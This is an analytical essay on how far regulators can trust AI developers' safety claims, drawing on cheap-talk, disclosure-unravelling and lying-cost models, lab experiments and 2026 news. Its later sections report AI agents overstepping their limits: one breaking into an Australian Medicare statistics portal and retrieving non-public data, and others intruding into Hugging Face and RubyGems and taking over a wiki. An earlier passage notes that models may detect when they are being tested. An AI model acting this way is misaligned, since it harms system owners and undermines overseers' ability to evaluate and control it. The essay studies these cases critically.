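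Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care. They also have too little reason to be candid. The rarer the disaster, the richer a firm must be for its statements to be credible.

### What a speaker can say when it wants approval regardless

A developer below the dividing line wants a release whether the model is safe or dangerous. Economists call such motives *state-independent*. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) work out what such a speaker can achieve when the hearer knows what it wants. Every message the speaker uses must bring it the same payoff, since otherwise it would send only the best one. If the hearer can only accept or reject a single proposal, every message must then lead to the same chance of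 acceptance, and neither side gains from talking.

A speaker who always wants the same verdict can still make credible comparisons. Suppose a model's safety in cybersecurity and its safety in biology are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The developer wants the regulator's estimates of both to be as high as possible. Before the developer says anything, both estimates are 0.5. If it says the model is riskier in cybersecurity than in biology and the regulator believes it, her estimate of cybersecurity safety falls to 1/3 and her estimate of biological safety rises to 2/3. The opposite claim would swap these figures, but the estimates would still add up to 1, so a developer that cares equally about both has no reason to lie.

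The developer might not care equally about the two areas. If limits on cyber work hurt it four times as much as limits on biology, the claim "safer in cyber" would be worth 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3 to it and the opposite claim only 2, so it would always say "safer in cyber". But *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, proves that some comparison remains credible however lopsided the speaker's motives are, as long as they are state-independent and the hearer knows them. The hearer has to take the favoured claim less literally. With weights of four to one, there is an equilibrium in which "safer in cyber" raises the cyber estimate only from 0.50 to 0.56 and lowers the biology estimate to 0.26, while "safer in biology" raises the biology estimate to 0.74 and lowers the cyber estimate to 0.44. Both claims are then worth 2.5 to the developer.

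OpenAI in effect made a comparison of this kind when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking but only "High" for biology. If the ratings were pure cheap talk, their order would be more credible than either rating alone, although OpenAI also set the thresholds.

A comparison doesn't show how safe the model is overall. In the example with equal weights, the two estimates add up to 1 before and after the developer speaks. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a speaker who cares about a weighted sum of N estimates can reveal almost everything about N − 1 dimensions, but that sum doesn't change. A regulator can learn a lot from such a speaker about where to add safeguards, but may learn very little about whether to allow the release.

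Whether the speaker wants to make comparisons depends on how others will use them. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a seller has two products, each equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1, and the buyer has an alternative whose value is just as uncertain. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 from either product and buys half the time. If the seller says which is better, the buyer expects 2/3 from that one and buys two thirds of the time. Both gain because the buyer needs only one good product.

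By contrast, a developer that needs approval from both a cyber regulator and a biology regulator would rather stay vague than compare the two risks. Suppose each regulator approves with a probability equal to her estimate of safety in her own field. The chance that both approve is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%, without a comparison, and 1/3 × 2/3, or 22%, with one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh make the same point about a political candidate who needs the support of two different groups of voters.

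In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if she is 75% sure it is the good one. The think tank gets 2 points if she adopts the second reform, 1 if she adopts the first and 0 if she adopts neither, regardless of which is good. If she believed everything it said, it would always recommend the second.

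In the think tank's best equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that is the good one, and also a third of the time when it isn't. That recommendation leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure, and she acts on it half the time, so it is worth 1 point on average to the think tank. When the think tank recommends the first reform, it is always telling the truth and she always follows the advice, which is also worth 1 point to it. The think tank is believable because it has weakened its preferred recommendation enough that it gains nothing by making it more often.

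Their general result is that a speaker can get a higher payoff than silence would bring if and only if some way of revealing information would guarantee at least that payoff, whichever message the speaker ends up sending. If the think tank revealed everything, it would earn 1 point after bad news and 2 after good news, so the most it can get is 1.

Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, give the lawmaker in this example 4 points for a good reform, 0 for a bad one and 3 for the status quo. She averages 3.33 points with the think tank's advice, compared with 3 if she had no adviser and 4 if she knew the truth, so she gets a third of what the think tank's knowledge could be worth to her.

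All these equilibria are fragile, because they require the speaker to be exactly indifferent between its messages. A slight preference that the hearer doesn't know about can break them. Steg and colleagues cite a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that none of the informative equilibria in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's setting survives even slight uncertainty about what the speaker wants. Chakraborty and Harbaugh are more optimistic when there are only a few kinds of speaker. For instance, if a salesperson may favour one of two companies, some comparison stays credible as long as there are at least three products.

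### When the hearer doesn't know the motives

Outsiders don't know how much of the harm from a disaster any AI developer expects to bear, or how much its managers care about the rest. The release game shows why a regulator can't solve this by estimating the average developer's motives.

Suppose half of all developers bear 1% of the harm and half bear 5%, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. The average share is 3%, above the dividing line of 2%, so a regulator who used the average would believe every claim completely. But the developers who bear 1% still call their dangerous models safe. If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, 10 of those 20 belong to these developers, so the regulator hears "safe" about 90 models, of which 80 are safe. She should be 88.9% confident that a model called safe is safe, not 100%.

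Now suppose half the developers bear 0.5% and half bear 2.5%. The average is 1.5%, below the line, so a regulator who used it would ignore everybody. Yet "safe" is again true 88.9% of the time, and "unsafe" is always true. The regulator needs to know how many developers fall on each side of the line, which an average doesn't show.

In this second case the regulator learns more than she would if every developer were known to bear 1.5%, so doubt about motives isn't always worse than certainty. Morgan and Stocken's *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (2003) studies financial analysts whose interests may or may not match those of investors. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that it has a similar implication, that communication can be better when an analyst's bias is uncertain than when it is known to be moderate.

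Morgan and Stocken also find that any such uncertainty rules out full disclosure, however honest the analyst is. Coarse categories, like those brokerages use to rate shares, arise without anyone imposing them. Analysts who share the investors' interests can sometimes make bad news credible, but never good news. The same is true in the release game, where the regulator can fully believe an honest developer's "unsafe" but can't tell its "safe" from a dishonest developer's. If she needs 90% confidence, she will block the honest developer's safe model, and nothing more it says can change her mind.

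Stock-market investors seem to reason roughly this way. Blanes i Vidal (2003) found, in a large database of analysts' earnings forecasts, that investors reacted more to bad news than to good news when the forecaster might be biased. The difference was larger where they had more reason to suspect bias.

Suspicion can also change what honest speakers say. In Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, 80 students at Indiana University played consultants and clients. Only the consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to the client and which was worth nothing. The client could choose either project or take an alternative worth between $0 and $10. Unbiased consultants earned $8 if the client chose either project, while biased ones earned $10 for A and $5 for B. Neither type earned anything if the client took the alternative.

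| Consultant | What the client knew | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | consultant is unbiased | 11% | 10% |
| Biased towards A | consultant is biased | 41% | 13% |
| Biased towards A | even odds of bias | 56% | 19% |
| Unbiased | even odds of bias | 13% | 51% |

The last row is surprising. When clients knew that a consultant was unbiased, the consultant recommended B in only about a tenth of the rounds where A was better. When clients suspected a bias, unbiased consultants recommended B in about half of those rounds. They had learned that clients were wary of A and that recommending B was more likely to win a sale.

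The clients didn't allow for this. They accepted 72% of recommendations for B when bias was possible, although Chung and Harbaugh calculate that 66% would have been best. When they knew that the consultant was biased towards A, they accepted only 45% of recommendations for A, when 68% would have been best. The experiment had only four sessions, so the figures for clients are rough, but the consultants' behaviour changed in the predicted direction in every session.

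This weakens the rule that statements against interest are easy to believe. The rule holds in the release game because a developer with a safe model only loses by calling it unsafe. It is less reliable when an admission can make a more valuable claim easier to believe. A company that outsiders suspect of playing down risks might stress a modest danger to make its main assurance sound candid, and it could be tempted to do so even if the assurance is true.

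Disclosing their interests doesn't always make speakers more honest. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, consultants lied less when clients knew their incentives. But Chung and Harbaugh also cite an earlier experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A regulator who knows a speaker's interests knows which way to correct a claim, but the claim may still be false, and the regulator may correct it by too much or too little.

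### Sincere over-optimism

A speaker can also mislead while believing what they say. Suppose a developer thinks 2% of models like its own are dangerous, and the regulator thinks 20% are. The model then passes a test that safe models are four times as likely to pass as dangerous ones. The developer's odds that the model is safe rise from 49:1 to 196:1, which raises its confidence from 98% to 99.5%. The regulator's odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, which raises her confidence from 80% to 94.1%.

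If both of them think a release requires 99% confidence, the developer will say in good faith that the model is safe enough. The regulator would disagree if she had seen the same test. Both reason correctly and want the same thing, and they differ only because they started from different beliefs. A test with a likelihood ratio of 100 would have made both of them more than 99% confident.

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, work out how far a difference of opinion acts like a bias. Their adviser and decision-maker share the same goals, but before any evidence arrives the adviser's estimate of the state is higher by µ. When a test result comes in, each gives it a weight ρ and gives their original estimate a weight 1 − ρ. The weight is

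ρ = σ₀² ÷ (σ₀² + σ₁²),

where σ₀² is the variance of their original beliefs and σ₁² is the variance of the test's error. The actions they prefer after the test differ by (1 − ρ)µ.

If µ is 0.2 and the test's error has the same variance as their original beliefs, ρ is 0.5 and the remaining gap is 0.1. The gap shrinks to 0.02 if the error variance is a ninth as large, but is still 0.18 if it is nine times as large. So an optimistic developer and a worried regulator should largely agree about faults that good tests can measure, but they could still disagree widely about catastrophic risk, where the tests are weak and Anthropic itself warns that models may detect that they are being tested.

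Making the developer pay for harm doesn't fix this, because it acts on its own estimate of π. In the first version of the release game, with H = 100 and G = 2, suppose the developer thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing harm when the real chance is 100%. It expects total harm of 1, which is less than G, so it would release the model even if it had to bear all the harm itself, and it would believe the release was good for the public. Fines for lying would do little to deter such a developer, since it isn't lying.

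A regulator can ask for the test results instead of the verdict and combine them with her own starting belief. If she hears only "the risk is very low", she gets the evidence mixed with the developer's opinion, and she can't separate the two unless she knows how optimistic the developer was before the tests.

Attitudes to testing may also help distinguish sincere optimists from speakers who simply want a release. In Che and Kartik's model, an optimist with µ = 0.2 thinks the decision-maker will choose an action 0.2 too low without a test. He expects a test with ρ = 0.5 to show that he is right and halve that gap, which would cut the squared loss from the disagreement from 0.04 to 0.01. An adviser who doesn't share that opinion but wants an action 0.2 higher for selfish reasons expects the test to leave the decision unchanged on average.

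The sincere optimist therefore has an extra reason to investigate. Che and Kartik find that a decision-maker does better choosing an adviser whose opinion differs at least slightly from hers than one who agrees with her completely, because he will work harder to find evidence.

An adviser who is eager to run tests may still not make all the results public. In this model, he cannot fake a result, but he can hide it and claim to have found nothing. An optimist hides some of the results that count against his view because he expects the decision-maker to overreact to them.

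## Provable facts and what to infer from silence

The adviser in Che and Kartik's model can prove or hide a test result but cannot fake one. Economists call such a result *hard evidence*. A developer has hard evidence when it can give a regulator the model, the test and the logs and let her rerun the test. She then need not worry that what she sees is false, but she still has to work out what the developer has left out.

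### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose a model's safety is a whole number from 1 to 5, and each level is equally likely. The developer knows the level and can either prove it or say nothing. The regulator wants to estimate the level correctly, and the developer wants her estimate to be as high as possible. Claims without proof would not help her, because every developer would claim a 5.

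If every developer kept quiet, the regulator would estimate 3, the average of all five levels. Developers at levels 4 and 5 could do better by proving their level, so they would. Only developers at levels 1 to 3 would then stay silent, and the regulator would lower her estimate of silent developers to 2. That gives developers at level 3 a reason to prove their level as well.

| Levels still silent | Regulator's estimate after silence | Levels that gain by disclosing |
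|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

The same step works for any number of levels. In a silent group with more than one level, the best developer is better than the group's average, so it gains by disclosing its level. The regulator ends up knowing every developer's level without any power to demand documents. Economists call this *unravelling*. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, trace the idea to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

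The argument depends on four conditions:

- hearers know that the speaker has the fact;
- proving it costs the speaker nothing;
- hearers know which way the speaker wants to move their estimate;
- hearers are sceptical of silence.

Unravelling also fails if the state can be indefinitely bad, as Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) show in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*. Hearers then have no worst case to assume, and however bad a state they infer from silence, some speakers have something worse to hide.

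### When proof is costly

Let safety run from 0 to 1 again, and let proving it cost the developer c. If all developers below some cut-off x stay silent, the regulator's estimate after silence is x/2. A developer at the cut-off must be indifferent between proving its level, which is worth x − c, and staying silent, which is worth x/2, so the cut-off is 2c. This is a simple version of a problem the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983.

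When c is 0.1, the worst fifth of developers stay silent. When c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses anything.

AI developers do face such costs. For example, a full account of how a safeguard works would help people who want to defeat it. But this excuse for silence isn't very reassuring. With c at 0.1, a developer whose model has a safety of 0.6 would rather disclose and end up with 0.5 than stay silent and have the regulator estimate 0.1. If a developer says that the cost of disclosure is too high, the regulator can infer that its evidence would not have raised her estimate by more than c.

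### When hearers don't know what the speaker wants

Some speakers gain nothing by proving the truth. Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who could prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. She has no reason to, because the seller would then raise the price to that amount. In settings like this, Ali and colleagues find equilibria with full, partial and no disclosure.

An AI developer may want to look capable to one audience and harmless to another. A company that wants to defend its network may prefer a model that is good at hacking, while a regulator may restrict the same model. Suppose hacking ability runs from 1 to 5, half of developers want to look capable and half want to look harmless, and hearers can't tell them apart. If hearers assume that a silent developer's model is at level 3, developers who want to look capable hide levels 1 and 2, and developers who want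 to look harmless hide levels 4 and 5. The hidden levels average 3, so the hearers' estimate is correct on average, and no developer gains by revealing a level it hides.

### When the speaker may have nothing to show

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye considered speakers who may have no evidence to disclose. Suppose a developer has tested its model with probability q. A developer that hasn't run tests can't prove that it hasn't, so a developer with bad results can stay silent and appear not to have run any.

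Again let x be the cut-off below which tested developers stay silent. Silence comes from two groups. Untested developers make up a share 1 − q of the total, and the safety of their models averages 1/2. Tested developers below the cut-off make up a share qx, and theirs averages x/2. The regulator's estimate after silence is therefore

[(1 − q) × ½ + qx × x/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qx].

A tested developer at the cut-off is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this estimate must equal x. Rearranging gives

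qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is

x = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) ÷ q.

| Chance q that the developer has tested | Tested developers who hide their result | All developers who are silent | Silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 10% | 90% |

Even a little doubt about whether developers have tested their models lets many of them hide bad results. At q = 0.9, only one developer in ten has not tested, but roughly the worst 24% of those that have tested stay silent. The regulator estimates a safety score of 0.24 for every silent developer, although the models behind the hidden results average only 0.12, and the most dangerous models gain the most from this. To reduce the share of hidden results from 24% to 9%, the chance that a developer has not tested must fall from one in ten to one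 in a hundred. A regulator therefore benefits from finding out whether a test took place, even if she can't see the result.

Hummel and colleagues show that different news stays hidden when the speaker's interests broadly follow the hearer's. Suppose the developer wants an action 0.1 above the true level, as in the interval model, and q is 0.9. The regulator then responds to silence with an action of 0.32. The developer prefers silence only if 0.32 is closer to what it wants than the regulator's response to the truth would be, which happens when safety is between 0.12 and 0.32. If its model has a safety of 0.05, the developer wants an action of 0.15, so it would rather prove the danger than let the regulator choose 0.32.

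A developer that admits its worst results but keeps quiet about moderately bad ones may want roughly what the regulator wants, whereas one that only wants approval hides the worst results and admits the moderate ones. Hummel and colleagues made this prediction about companies and their investors, and noted that it still needed an empirical test.

### When the speaker would rather not find out

Developers may also choose not to test. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites a 1985 paper by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it.

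Whether this is worthwhile depends on how strict the hearer is. In the earlier example, where 80 of 100 models are safe, a regulator who needs only 70% confidence allows every untested model. A developer that tests and has to show her the result gets a release only 80% of the time, so it would rather not test. If she needs 90% confidence, the developer has to test to have any chance of a release.

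A duty to publish all results can discourage testing if developers have no duty to test. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, suppose that testing is free and there is no duty to publish. The regulator gives an estimate of 0.5 to any developer it believes hasn't tested. Such a developer could test in secret, publish any result above 0.5 and otherwise stay silent, which would raise its average estimate to 0.625. Every developer would do this, so the regulator would come to read silence as a bad result, and unravelling would follow. If developers have to publish every result, testing brings them 0.5 on average, the same as not testing, so even a very small cost would deter them from testing.

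### What people infer from silence in experiments

Jin and colleagues tested unravelling on 324 people at Harvard Business School, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired speakers and hearers at random, drew a secret number from 1 to 5 and showed it to the speaker. The speaker could report the number or skip, but could not lie. The hearer then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Hearers earned more for accurate guesses, while speakers earned more for high ones.

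In equilibrium, speakers report every number above 1, and hearers guess 1 after silence. The actual speakers reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 11% of the time.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number behind silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
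| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average number behind silence, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

These speakers also hid some 2s and 3s, so guessing 1 every time would have been wrong, but hearers' guesses were too high even allowing for that. In a version with ten numbers and 84 other participants, hearers again guessed too high after silence, averaging 3.4 when the true average was 2.6.

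The speakers understood this well. In the two groups without feedback, they estimated afterwards that hearers had guessed 2.27 and 2.14 on average after silence, which was close to the truth. A speaker who has a 2 and expects a guess above 2 does better by hiding it, so most of the missing disclosure was a sensible response to credulous hearers. Hearers thought that speakers reported a 2 only about 30% of the time, so they overestimated how often silence hid a 2. In the groups with changing roles, people who judged hearers well as speakers were still too credulous when they became hearers themselves.

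Higher stakes made little difference. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten in an extra task, hearers still earned about 9% less than the best guess would have, compared with about 10% less before. Showing participants statistics on speakers' behavior didn't help either. After the 45 rounds, those with changing roles saw how often speakers in their session had reported and hidden each number, but their guesses after silence did not fall in the five more rounds they played.

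Feedback after every round did help. In the last 15 rounds, hearers who received it guessed almost exactly right on average. Hearers rarely get such feedback about a catastrophic risk that a developer chose not to mention.

Proof can still convey far more than unverified claims, even to naive hearers. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) compares the two in one experiment. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing two blue balls and one red one, and the speaker saw its colour. The hearer won $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the speaker won $2 if the hearer guessed red. In some sessions the speaker could say anything, while in others the speaker had to tell the truth or send no message.

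The speaker also announced a policy, such as always reporting a blue ball, and could secretly revise it after seeing the ball. In 2017, Fréchette and colleagues presented preliminary results that included sessions where the announced policy was binding only 20% of the time. In those sessions, the correlation between the ball's colour and the hearer's guess was 0.80 when speakers couldn't lie and 0.09 when they could, whereas the theory predicts 1 and 0.

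Proof is less informative when the speaker can commit to a policy in advance. If the policy always binds, the speaker's best plan is to prove half of the blue balls and stay silent about the rest, including every red one. Half of the silent cases are then red, so the hearer may as well guess red, and the speaker can win two thirds of the time instead of one third. The real speakers did not use this power fully. They proved about half of their red balls, and the correlation was 0.67 instead of the predicted 0.50. Still, a company that writes its own disclosure rules in advance could choose rules that make its silence look harmless.

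### Selective and late disclosure by AI developers

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models, based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In trials on the real site, submitting several versions could bring an advantage even when they were identical.

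None of these companies had to invent a score, but readers couldn't see how many other results existed. This violated the condition that hearers know which facts the speaker has. If results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single one would average 0.5 and the best of ten would average 0.91. Readers who knew there had been ten attempts could correct for this. The same trick would work with safety tests if a developer ran them under several settings and published the most flattering result.

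The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for how much they publish about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies, so the fall may overstate any change in behaviour, but these changes less easily explain the gap between companies in the same year. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that companies scored low on disclosing information about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release.

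Different conditions probably failed for different topics. A developer knows what data and computing power it used, so nobody can mistake its silence for ignorance. But details of training could help rivals or people who want to sue, so disclosing them could hurt the developer. Customers must also be less sceptical than the theory requires, or companies in the middle of the ranking would publish more to distinguish themselves from those at the bottom. A developer may, however, have no data on the effects of its models after release, perhaps because it chose not to collect any.

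AI developers have also disclosed safety findings late. In September 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had often waited to disclose misbehaviour by its models until it could put several cases into one report or add them to a new model's system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The oldest of six cases it published that month dated from October 2025. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

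Everyone can see when a developer doesn't publish a system card or refuses an audit, and customers can treat either as bad news. A missing finding is much harder to notice. People who read OpenAI's earlier system cards had no way to know that the company was holding back further cases, so here too the audience didn't know what information the company had.

The Australian government had the same problem when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August,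 after reviewing past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency responsible, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident until nine days later.

OpenAI itself, then, may not have known about the breach for up to 54 days. That is Dye's case of a speaker without evidence, although OpenAI decided how soon to search its own records. For at least another 29 days, OpenAI knew and the government did not. Even very sceptical officials would have learned nothing from its silence, because they had no reason to expect a message. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. Most companies have no break-in to report on most days, and officials could not have told OpenAI's silence from theirs.

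ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". A public announcement could also have pointed other attackers to a weakness that nobody had fixed, which was a reason to delay the announcement but not a private warning to the portal's owner. In the company's favour, it reported a breach that the government had missed.

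OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the email. The company aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, but it set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that affect outsiders go on this "slow track", and the post did not appear to mention the Australian breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Outsiders therefore can't infer much from silence about the cases that affect them, unless a law sets a deadline. OpenAI also warned that its reports describe individual cases and don't show how often models misbehave.

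Hummel and colleagues predict that a speaker whose interests broadly match its hearers' will admit the worst news and withhold milder news. Some of OpenAI's choices fit this prediction. In July 2026 it disclosed a serious intrusion by its agents into Hugging Face, a software platform. But it chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and later said that this hadn't amounted to a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Yet OpenAI acknowledged another intrusion, into the RubyGems software repository, only after others had made it public. These few cases can't settle what OpenAI's silence usually means, because they leave out any incident that no one has reported.

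## Penalties for false statements

A developer's word can carry some weight before anyone has checked it if a false statement is likely to cost the developer something later. Let g be the gain from a lie, d the chance that someone detects and proves it, and F the penalty. A penalty deters a developer that cares only about money if

d × F ≥ g.

Deterring a lie worth $100 million requires a penalty of at least $200 million if half of such lies are discovered, and at least $10 billion if only one in a hundred is.

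In the yes-or-no release game, the developer that bears 1% of the harm gains a net 1 by calling a dangerous model safe. With a 10% chance of detection, a penalty of 10 would remove its incentive to lie. But the penalty comes out of the same assets as the damages, so if the lie is discovered only after a disaster has bankrupted the firm, the penalty adds nothing to what the firm stood to lose.

### Why nearly everyone exaggerates

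A developer can exaggerate many safety claims by a little or a lot. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a loss from exaggeration to the interval model. A developer that claims a safety of x when the truth is t loses k(x − t)², on top of its usual loss from the regulator's action. This added loss may come from a dislike of lying, the effort of falsifying records, or a fine. If it comes from a fine of f(x − t)² and the chance of detection is d, then k = d × f.

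Complete honesty is not an equilibrium, however high k is. If every developer told the truth and the regulator believed them all, a developer could move the regulator's action the way it wants by exaggerating slightly. The penalty would be almost zero, because it depends on the square of the exaggeration.

Exaggeration has to grow until a little more is no longer worthwhile. If the regulator can work out t from the claim, she chooses t, and the developer gains at a rate of 2b by seeming slightly safer. To seem slightly safer it must raise its claim at the rate x′(t), and raising the claim costs 2k(x − t) per unit. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

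x′(t) = b ÷ [k(x − t)].

The developer with the worst possible model has no reason to exaggerate if hearers will identify it anyway, so x(0) = 0. The solution is

t = x − (b/k)(1 − e^(−kx/b)).

In this example, b = 0.2 and k = 1, so overstating safety by a given amount lowers the developer's payoff as much as an action that differs from its ideal by the same amount.

| True safety | Developer's claim | Regulator's action |
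|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.73 to 1 | 1 | 0.86 |

The exaggeration levels off near b ÷ k, which is 0.2 here. The regulator subtracts it and so learns the exact safety of any model below 0.73. The scale is too short for all developers with safer models to exaggerate this much, so they all claim a perfect 1, and she acts on the group's average safety. A developer at the cut-off loses 0.079 whether it reveals its level or joins the top group. If it reveals its level, it loses 0.040 from the regulator's action and 0.039 from exaggerating, compared with 0.004 and 0.075 if it joins the top group.

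The regulator is right on average, but an honest developer is worse off. If a developer with a model at 0.40 claims exactly 0.40, the regulator assumes the usual exaggeration and puts the model at 0.23. The developer's penalty for lying falls by 0.036, but its loss from the regulator's action rises from 0.040 to 0.139. The developer therefore has to exaggerate for the regulator to infer its true level. Developers below the top group would all gain if they could agree to report truthfully, because the regulator would learn the same facts and none of them would be penalized for exaggerating.

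The table below shows how the penalty for lying changes what the regulator learns when b = 0.2. Every row except the first uses the equilibrium with a single group at the top.

| Cost of lying, k | Share of models in the top group | Regulator's error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | 90% | 0.061 |
| 0.25 | 63% | 0.021 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.00004 |

Even a modest penalty for lying weakens the case for letting developers decide for themselves, which would leave the regulator with an error variance of 0.04. In the same uniform-quadratic setting, Kartik's numerical results show that listening is better than delegation at every level of bias once k reaches 0.25. A penalty can also make a strongly biased developer informative, because a developer with bias b conveys some information when b < k + 1/4. A developer with b = 0.5 conveys nothing under cheap talk but conveys something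 once k exceeds 0.25.

### Hearers who believe every word

Credulous hearers can also limit exaggeration. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) models an audience in which a share α of hearers take every claim literally, and the speaker can't tell which ones. If the speaker exaggerates too much, the credulous hearers go further than the speaker wants. Over most of the range of t, the speaker therefore claims t + b/α, where t is the true value and b is the speaker's bias.

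If b is 0.05 and half the hearers are credulous, developers whose true safety is at most 0.88 exaggerate it by 0.10, and those above 0.88 all claim 1 or close to it. When the exaggeration is 0.10, sceptical hearers subtract it and learn the truth, while credulous hearers overestimate safety by 0.10.

| Share of credulous hearers | Exaggeration | Models that sceptics can identify exactly | Average squared error: credulous, sceptical |
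|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | up to 0.88 | 0.0094, 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.17 | up to 0.82 | 0.0247, 0.0005 |

A warning campaign that turned 20 of every 100 listeners into sceptics would help those 20, but the 30 who remained credulous would be misled more than before. The average error across the audience would rise from 0.0048 to 0.0077. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the speaker's bias, for example by cutting ties between experts and interest groups, is a safer policy than educating the audience.

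This limit on exaggeration exists only if the speaker loses when people trust it too much. A company loses, for example, when its customers rely on a faulty agent and delete their own files. But a developer that wants to release its system regardless of its test results has no such reason to hold back, and a credulous audience would encourage it to exaggerate.

### Reports tied to an internal score

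Investigators often can't check a claim against the truth, so they check it against the company's own records. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies a speaker who is penalized when a report departs from an internal standard that only the speaker sees, such as a checklist score or the output of a company's own risk model. The speaker also knows the true state.

Suppose the true state has a variance of 1, and the score equals the state plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving the report away from the score costs the speaker c/2 times the squared distance. Bertomeu's formulas then give these results for a speaker with b = 0.25:

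| Cost c | Share of the score's error that enters the report | Hearer's remaining uncertainty | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely high | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 11% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.2% | 2.4 |

Strict enforcement makes the report less informative. A developer that must repeat its checklist score exactly passes on every mistake in the checklist. If the penalty for departing from the score is small, the developer can base its report on what it knows, and the hearer can subtract the average exaggeration. Bertomeu proves more generally that communication can approach full revelation as the penalty shrinks towards zero, although with no penalty at all the game is cheap talk again.

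In the example, the speaker's average penalty for departing from the score is 0.03 when c is 2 and 0.31 when c is 0.1, and it keeps growing as c falls further. The result also requires a scale with no maximum. In Kartik's model, where claims can't exceed 1, nearly everyone claims the maximum when penalties are very small. Most scorecards have a best possible grade, so a regulator shouldn't expect weak enforcement to reveal everything.

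When interests are very close, both sides do better with cheap talk and no score. Cheap talk already sorts states into narrow categories, so a score adds little within each one. Adding a score also makes the higher of two neighbouring categories more attractive to a speaker on the boundary, so the categories have to become wider to keep the speaker honest. At a moderate bias the ranking can reverse, and in one of Bertomeu's examples both sides do better with a verbal category and a score together than with either alone.

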